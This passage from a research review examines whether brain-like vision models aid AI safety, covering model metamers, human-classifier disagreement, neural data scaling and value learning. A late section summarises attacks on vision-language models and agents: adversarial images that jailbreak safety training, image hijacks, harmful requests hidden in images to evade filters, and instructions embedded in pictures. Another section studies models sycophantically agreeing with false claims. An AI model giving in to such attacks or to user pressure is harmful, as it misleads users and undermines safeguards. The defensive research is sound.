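A model metamer is roughly the opposite of an adversarial example. It is an image that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph although it may look completely different to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until one layer's activations matched those for a real photograph:

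$$x' = \arg\min_z \frac{\|f_\ell(z) - f_\ell(x)\|}{\|f_\ell(x)\|}$$

Here *f*_ℓ gives the activations of layer ℓ. In a feedforward network, if *x*′ matches the photograph *x* at layer ℓ, it also matches at every later layer, so the network gives both images the same label. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should be able to recognise *x*′ too.

People assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early layers of ten networks trained in the usual way, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for metamers from the last layers, which often looked like noise. Three of these networks had placed first, second and fourth on Brain-Score's neural benchmarks at the time. Training without labels didn't solve the problem, and neither did training on restyled images that make a network rely less on texture.

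Adversarial training made the metamers considerably more recognisable to people, though still not fully recognisable. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness and metamer recognisability were not significantly correlated (0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared a version of AlexNet with the simulated V1 from VOneNet against a version that blurs its signals slightly before shrinking them. The two were equally robust, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more easily, even though the simulated V1 was designed to imitate the brain.

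Across 26 vision networks, neural predictivity, measured by Brain-Score for V1, V2, V4 and IT, did not correlate significantly with the recognisability of metamers for any of the four areas after correction for multiple tests.

When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) offers further support. It describes metamers that match several networks at once and can look natural and recognisable even when they come from late layers. Comparing the outputs of several different networks might therefore catch some errors that nobody would foresee from one network alone.

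### Where robust classifiers and people disagree

The steering experiments start from one network and test whether people or neurons respond as it predicts. Reznik and colleagues instead looked for images on which two robust classifiers disagree, then asked people to decide between the two answers. They used four leading classifiers, all adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

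To make an image, they assigned a different category to each of two classifiers, such as "lion" to one and "golden retriever" to the other. An image generator trained on ImageNet produced candidates, and a search algorithm adjusted the generator's input to minimise the loss

$$-\log\,(p_1 \times p_2)$$

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the first classifier gives to its assigned category, and *p*₂ is the probability that the second gives to its own. The loss is low only when both probabilities are high. The search needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it. The generator keeps the images object-like, whereas earlier attempts to make robust models disagree by changing pixels directly often produced images people couldn't recognise.

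The researchers kept 1,008 images covering all six pairs of classifiers and eight categories. Sixty participants judged 168 images each, so ten people saw each image. For each image, they chose between its two assigned categories and rated their confidence.

| Prediction of a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images built to expose it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images built to expose the others | 64.6–72.0% |
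| 17 further robust classifiers, average over all images | 67.3% |
| Another participant | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other participants, on images built to expose a given classifier | 85.0–86.8% |

Part of the first result follows from the design, which forced the four classifiers' average score to be about 50%. The two classifiers behind an image always disagreed, and participants had to pick one of their two answers, so every choice matched exactly one classifier. One classifier could still have scored far above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. With real participants, none of the four scored anywhere near this.

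Ambiguous images don't explain the result, because even on images that all ten people classified the same way, the four classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When confidence was taken into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive relationship with human judgements, and the two transformers showed no significant one.

The 17 further classifiers are a fairer test because the researchers didn't use them to make or choose the images. These classifiers did better than chance but agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they shared no alternative to human judgement that a supervisor could learn.

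The researchers selected images on which two robust classifiers had already disagreed, so these percentages do not estimate how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary photographs. The selected images are likely to be difficult for similar classifiers too. The researchers did not use human responses to select the images, which may make people look more consistent by comparison.

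### How both findings can hold

Adversarial training requires a network to give stable answers within a small distance of its training images. It does not specify where the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" should lie beyond that distance. Reznik and colleagues' images were not confined to that range, so a classifier can meet the training requirement and still draw its boundaries where no person would.

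The two kinds of experiment also select images differently. Suppose that a network's leaning towards "lion" is *m* = *s* + *e*, where *s* is common to people and robust networks and *e* is peculiar to the network. People's leaning is *h* = *s* + *u*, where *u* is common to people alone. If these parts are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and *s* and *e* have variances *S* and *V*, then

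$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid m_1 = a] = \frac{S}{S+V}\,a, \qquad \mathbb{E}[h \mid m_1 = a,\; m_2 = -a] = 0$$

Steering resembles the first case. An image that pushes one network strongly towards "lion" also pushes people that way on average, even if they share only part of what drives the network. In the second case, two networks favor opposite answers equally strongly. These preferences cancel, so neither network predicts what people will say. A third network still does better than chance because it shares *s* with people, and people agree with each other even more because they share both *s* and *u*. The results in the table follow this order.

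The type of adversarial training may matter too. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets, while the steering experiments mainly used networks trained with ℓ2 budgets. In the 2023 experiment, Gaziv and colleagues found that ℓ∞-trained networks were significantly worse than ℓ2-trained ones at steering people towards a chosen category. ℓ2-trained networks might therefore do better on images like those Reznik and colleagues used, though probably not well enough to match people.

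### Training on human judgements

If the aim is a network whose errors people can predict, training it on human judgements is more direct than training it on neural recordings. Fine-tuning on recordings from monkey IT made networks behave more like people, but human choices are easier to collect and cover many more objects.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used people's choices in the THINGS odd-one-out task. They first applied a linear adjustment to a large vision model so that it imitated the choices and their uncertainty. This "teacher" predicted 61.7% of choices, close to the ceiling of 66.7% set by people's disagreements with one another. The teacher then labelled new triplets of ImageNet photographs. For each triplet it gave a probability *q*ₖ that photograph *k* was the odd one out, and the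 researchers fine-tuned other networks to reduce the difference between those probabilities and their own, *p*ₖ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The method needs only a modest set of human choices, because the teacher can label any number of further images.

The largest gains came on triplets that mixed broad categories. Before training, a standard classifier might represent a lizard much like some plants because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed the lizard with other animals. The networks predicted the majority's choice on such triplets 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% afterwards. Individual people agreed with each other 62% of the time.

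On the same kind of triplet, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times also rose, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This helps with supervision because uncertainty that is high where people hesitate is a usable warning. The networks also became more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons when given one labelled example per category, and their accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

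The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, so the gain there isn't evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks. A network could also group pictures as people do but misname ones that people find easy. For example, it could group lizards with other animals and still mistake a clear photograph of a lizard for a snake.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths found similar evidence by comparing 491 existing vision models. The models whose representations were most like people's performed better on naturally difficult images and when the type of image changed. But the most and the least human-like models were both better at learning from a few examples than those in between. Moving a model slightly closer to human judgements might therefore not help, or might even make it worse.

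The neural harmonizer trains networks to rely on the image regions that people find informative, which can also change where an attack has to alter the image. In *Adversarial alignment* (2023), Linsley and colleagues looked for the smallest successful attacks on many ImageNet networks. Attacks on more accurate networks required larger changes, but those changes fell less on the regions people use. Attacks on harmonized networks required changes that were both large enough for people to detect and concentrated on those regions. A person checking the image would therefore be more likely to notice the attack, because it has to alter the parts they would look at anyway.

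## What better vision models could contribute to AI safety

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make the fullest case that neuroscience can help make AI safe. They are mainly concerned with future AI agents that act on their own. Even an agent with harmless goals can cause harm if it misperceives its surroundings. A network that learned to represent images as the brain does should perceive more reliably, so an agent that relied on it should act more safely.

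The claim that perception matters for safety is the easiest to accept. Mineault and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that encounters a broken traffic light in a snowstorm just as a child runs into the street. Nobody can collect training data for every such combination. They also argue that an AI system without human concepts may misinterpret human instructions in unfamiliar situations.

It is less clear how a network would acquire the brain's reliability. One proposal is to build sensory digital twins, large networks trained to predict how neurons in a sensory system respond to any input. Researchers would study the twin's internal workings to learn how it represents images so robustly, then build the same principles into other AI systems. Mineault and colleagues also consider neural co-training, which they call neural data augmentation.

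They concede that they have no theory of why co-training makes networks more robust and don't know whether it could ever compete with the best defences. They call the direct path from neural data to robustness "rather narrow" and put more hope in brain research inspiring new algorithms. That hope is reasonable, but it is a better reason to study the brain than to trust a network because it has a high neural predictivity score.

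### Brain data against adversarial training

To see what brain data might add, Mineault and colleagues ran simulations in which an adversarially trained network stood in for the brain. This "teacher" could supply as much data as they wanted. They trained a "student" network either on the teacher's labels alone or on both its labels and the similarities between its internal representations of different examples at three layers. The examples were clean, as they are in neural co-training, and came from MNIST-1D, a dataset of simple artificial signals. The results below are for the smallest training set and a perturbation budget of 0.16.

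| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's internal similarities | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Copying a robust system's responses to clean examples clearly helped, but adversarial training helped more. Combining the two gained at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone. Mineault and colleagues point out that even this could be useful, since gaining one point through adversarial training alone can take about twice as much computation.

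However, in a second simulation, on CIFAR-10, the benefit shrank when the researchers added noise to the teacher's activations, and it disappeared with enough noise. Real recordings are noisy, so the researchers suggest first filtering out the noise with a digital twin, much as Li and colleagues did with their predictive model of mouse V1. The simulations also relied on a robust teacher. Guo and colleagues found that small image changes could strongly alter the responses of single IT sites, so IT recordings may be a less robust teacher than the simulated one.

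Adversarial training also has much stronger results on real photographs than training on monkey IT. Reznik and colleagues list a large transformer, Swin-L, that correctly classifies 79.7% of clean ImageNet photographs and 62.3% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. That budget is 16 times the one in Dapello and colleagues' main test of IT training. According to Mineault and colleagues' summary, IT training raised accuracy under attack by 20.9 percentage points on images similar to the training images, and by 11.1 points on photographs from another collection with a budget about twice as large.

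These figures are not directly comparable. Swin-L's 62.3% is an accuracy over 1,000 categories, while the IT results are improvements over an ordinary network on different and narrower sets of images. AutoAttack is also a stronger test than PGD. Swin-L has 197 million parameters and was trained for 300 passes through the data with heavy image augmentation. Model size and training choices like these matter a lot even when the defence is the same. ResNet-101, a smaller network with a shorter period of adversarial training, reaches only 42.2% on the same test.

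A fair comparison would adversarially train two copies of a network, one with a neural target and one without, then run AutoAttack on both with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Mineault and colleagues criticize most studies for comparing brain-trained networks only with ordinary ones. Until someone makes the fair comparison, adversarial training remains the better-supported protection against this kind of attack.

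The best argument for looking beyond adversarial training is the amount of computation it takes. Swin-L's training used three PGD steps per weight update, so each update took roughly four times as much computation as usual. Mineault and colleagues report that the most robust CIFAR networks took about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5 and were still less robust than people. They cite a prediction that human-level robustness on ImageNet would take several orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4. But training with brain data is not obviously less demanding. Jain and colleagues' co-training was several times slower than ordinary training, even without counting the work of implanting electrodes and recording from monkeys. A fixed V1 front end avoids most of this computation and data collection, but the evidence for it is good only against very small attacks.

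### How much neural data there is

Mineault and colleagues estimated how much recording a digital twin would need by combining the results of ten studies. The share of a neuron's explainable variance that a twin predicts followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of recording time *t*:

$$\mathrm{FEVE} = \sigma(a \log t + c)$$

Here FEVE is that share, σ is the logistic function, and *a* and *c* are fitted constants. Extending the curves to 80% gives about 3 hours of recording for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4. A single session with current temporary probes lasts three to four hours, so V4 would take several days of recording from the same neurons. Mineault and colleagues expect areas beyond V4 to be even harder. The estimates are optimistic because the test images mostly resembled the training images.

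Those hours are what it takes to model one neuron. For safety, the valuable part of a twin is its core, the shared network that turns an image into features. A separate weighted sum of those features, the readout, then predicts each neuron. A poor core limits every neuron's prediction, however much data goes into the readout. In data from mouse V1, the fitted constant *a* was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. To move the core as far along its S-shaped curve as a doubling of data moves the readout, researchers would therefore need

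$$2^{1.13/0.15} \approx 185$$

times as much data, counted as recording time multiplied by the number of neurons. That is about seven and a half doublings. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. At those rates, better equipment alone would take about 39 or 12 years to supply the data. The computation available to AI developers doubles every 6 to 10 months.

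Researchers can make progress with existing equipment by training a core on data pooled from many sessions and animals. In one study, a core trained on eight mice let researchers model a new mouse from 16 minutes of recording instead of 76. Public archives hold about 3.3 million neuron-hours of single-neuron recordings from animals, but the data are badly distributed for this purpose. On DANDI, the main archive for such data, the ten largest datasets account for more than 94% of the total, and they come mostly from zebrafish and mice, with only one from macaques.

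Human judgements are an alternative to neural data, and Mineault and colleagues argue that neural data are worth the trouble only if they contain information that behaviour can't reveal or provide more information for the money. They estimate that people convey about 10 bits of information a second through behaviour. The best fMRI decoding in their survey reached 6.95 bits a second, and decoding from electrodes implanted in the cortex reached 13.33.

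Behaviour can reveal a lot about object recognition, since people can say which pictures look alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues obtained broad improvements by training on these similarity judgements. The case for neural data may be stronger for what people can't report, such as the intermediate stages of vision in V2 or V4.

### Whether human-like representations help a system learn values

A more ambitious argument is that a system will learn what people value more easily if it represents the world as they do. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with written descriptions of actions, not images. Suppose a household robot steals some candy and its owner objects. The robot should infer that it must also avoid other actions the owner considers similar, without trying each one. It will draw the right inferences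 only if its sense of similarity resembles the owner's.

The researchers took 50 action descriptions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a break while working from home. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions in each pair were. A simple learning agent then chose repeatedly among ten actions at a time and received a score close to the human rating of its choice. The agent's sense of similarity came from one of 20 language models and stayed fixed. In their theoretical analysis, the agent predicts the ratings of new actions as

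$$\hat{y}_{new} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

Here *y* holds the ratings received so far, *K* the similarities among the actions already rated, and *K*∗ the similarities between those actions and the new ones. The prediction is a weighted sum of past ratings, with weights determined by the similarities. Errors in *K*∗ harm the prediction more than errors of the same size in *K*, because *K*∗ is used to generalize from old actions to new ones.

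Each agent learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the more moral the agent's choices were. This correlation was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. The same pattern appeared on new actions for eight other qualities, including fairness, honesty and compassion, but not for how difficult an action was.

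Wynn and colleagues also ran a control in which the similarity between actions depended only on the length of their descriptions. While learning about morality, an agent that used human similarity judgments chose an action with a morality rating below 50 about 38 times in 1,000, compared with 594 times for one that used length. When the reward was description length instead, the length-based agent did better during learning. Human-like similarity therefore helps with learning human values specifically, not with every task.

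The experiment may have made the task easier than it sounds. Someone asked to compare stealing a quarter with refusing to pay a taxi driver may call them similar because both are wrong. The similarity ratings would then already contain part of the moral judgement the agent had to learn. IT recordings would not contain that judgement, so a network trained on them might learn to group two photographs of dogs but not two thefts.

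The benefit was also slight when large language models acted as the agents. Nine of them made almost no immoral choices, probably because developers had already trained them on human preferences. The average rating of a model's choices correlated at only 0.1 with how human-like its similarities were. A harder task might have shown a larger effect.

Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning human values, and the formula shows why they aren't sufficient. If ratings are measured from a neutral point of zero and a trainer reverses the sign of every rating in *y*, the sign of every prediction reverses too. An agent whose similarities matched those of humans perfectly would then learn to prefer cruelty as quickly as it would otherwise have learned to avoid it.

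### Whether brain-like vision helps a model resist pressure

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, tested whether models with more brain-like vision are less sycophantic, meaning less likely to abandon what they see to agree with the user. They studied 12 vision-language models, which combine a vision network with a language model so that they can answer questions about pictures.

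One study first used ridge regression to predict fMRI responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset from each model's vision network. It then tested each model with 6,400 false claims about photographs, for example that a clearly visible dog was not there. If the model disagreed, a second message applied more pressure, sometimes with invented statistics or appeals to authority. The study used 76,800 prompts in total. One model ended up agreeing with the false claim 3.7% of the time, and another 99.5% of the time.

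Overall brain alignment did not significantly predict how often a model gave in (*r* = −0.255, *p* = 0.424). Alignment with early visual cortex correlated more strongly (*r* = −0.441), with a 95% bootstrap interval that excluded zero (−0.740 to −0.031). Shah and colleagues call this region V1–V3, although it also includes human V4. They suggest that representing edges and positions accurately helps keep the model's answers consistent with the picture when the user contradicts it.

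The statistics are too weak to support that explanation. The ordinary test of a correlation with *n* = 12 models gives

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = -0.441\sqrt{\frac{10}{1-0.194}} \approx -1.55$$

which corresponds to a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.15. The researchers' own permutation test gave 0.071, but it counted only negative correlations. A rank correlation calculated from their published scores is slightly stronger, at −0.50, but still not significant (*p* is about 0.10). Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow with so few models, and this was the most favourable of six brain regions.

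Shah and colleagues also point out that the correlation stayed negative whichever of the 12 models they left out. They treat this as strong evidence, with a probability below 0.001 if there were no relationship. That figure would be right for 12 independent results, but any two of these subsets share 10 of their 11 models, so their correlations were bound to be similar.

The researchers then tested for correlations between six brain regions and five kinds of false claim. Only one of the 30 correlations had a *p*-value below 0.05. It linked early visual cortex to resisting claims that a visible object was absent (*r* = −0.597, *p* = 0.040). With 30 tests and no real relationships, one or two such results are expected by chance, and this one isn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

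The test may also not have measured vision, because every claim was false and a model that disagreed with everything would have had a perfect score without using the picture. SmolVLM-500M, the most resistant model, agreed with none of the 6,400 first claims. The smaller SmolVLM-256M has the same type of vision network and a similar early visual score (0.329 against 0.350), yet it gave in 98.6% of the time. LFM-2-VL-1B and LFM-2-VL-8B have identical rates on all three measures of sycophancy, which could reflect a fixed pattern of answering or an error in processing the answers.

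Training in conversation probably matters more than the vision network. Qwen2-VL-2B had the best early visual score but gave in 73.1% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored lower and gave in 8.5% of the time. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that good vision is not enough if the language model is too compliant. They propose training a vision network to match early visual cortex and then repeating the test. That experiment would be much more informative if it mixed true and false claims and included a version trained on shuffled recordings.

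### Images that attack a whole system

Robust vision affects a model's conduct more directly when an attacker alters the image. If the model writes text or takes actions, a successful attack can change what it does as well as how it labels the image. Shah and colleagues cite three examples. Qi and colleagues (2023) used adversarial images to make safety-trained language models with vision produce harmful content. Bailey and colleagues (2024) built "image hijacks" that force a model to give an output the attacker chose. Li and colleagues (2025) found that harmful requests can get past text-based safety filters when part of the request is in an image.

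An attacker could use a manipulated image to make an agent that browses the web or operates a computer output a command of the attacker's choice. A more robust vision network should make such images harder to build, which is probably the most practical way better vision could make AI agents safer. But experiments on brain-trained networks mainly tested attacks on image classifiers. Shao and colleagues' test of image captioning came closest to testing a multimodal system, so it remains unknown whether brain data would help prevent attackers from hijacking agents.

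An attacker who controls a web page can also make visible changes to an image, larger than a small perturbation budget allows, because there may be no person watching. They can even write an instruction in the picture. A model with perfect human vision would read that instruction correctly, and its safety would then depend on whether it had learned to ignore commands from strangers.

### Human flaws and human aims

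A common objection is that copying the brain would copy its faults. Mineault and colleagues list war, bias and favouritism among the things nobody should want to reproduce, and they propose copying only desirable properties, such as robust perception. That is a good answer where researchers understand a property well enough to build it in. Training on brain recordings is much less selective, because the network learns to match whatever the recordings contain, including any weaknesses.

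Anthony Zador, who wrote the roadmap's section on evolution, argues that human-like errors are an advantage. He contrasts them with "alien errors" that no person would make, such as labelling a cow on sand as a camel. He thinks people would rightly reject a self-driving car that occasionally swerved into a yard and hit a child, even if its overall safety record was better than that of human drivers. He proposes training AI on a sequence of tasks that follows the course of evolution, so his argument supports human-like errors as a goal but doesn't show that brain recordings are the way to reach it. Adversarial training alone doesn't reach that goal, since robust classifiers still disagree with people on many images.

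Human-like errors are easier to foresee, which helps a designer decide where not to use a model, but the ones that remain are harder for a human reviewer to catch. If a person and a model each misread 5% of images independently, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of them, and the person will catch most of the model's errors. If they misread exactly the same images, the person will catch none.

A fundamental objection is that a system can perceive well without having good aims. More reliable vision could help an autonomous weapon find people as well as help a delivery robot avoid them. Mineault and colleagues partly accept this by separating robustness from specification, the problem of getting a system to do what people intend. They treat better vision as one component of a safe system. For specification, they look to other kinds of brain data, including recordings of people making moral and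 social decisions.

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), Karpov, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned language models on fMRI recordings of people judging harmful and impure acts, on a benchmark of everyday moral questions, or on both. Adding the brain data did not consistently improve accuracy on the moral questions, nor did it make the models better at predicting brain activity. The largest model's predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.271 before fine-tuning and at 0.237 to 0.273 afterwards.

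The experiment used small models, with at most 864 million parameters, and little brain data. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may explain such null results, and Karpov and colleagues also call for more recordings. A larger experiment might well teach a model which acts people judge to be wrong. But whether the model then avoided those acts would depend on what the rest of its training rewarded.
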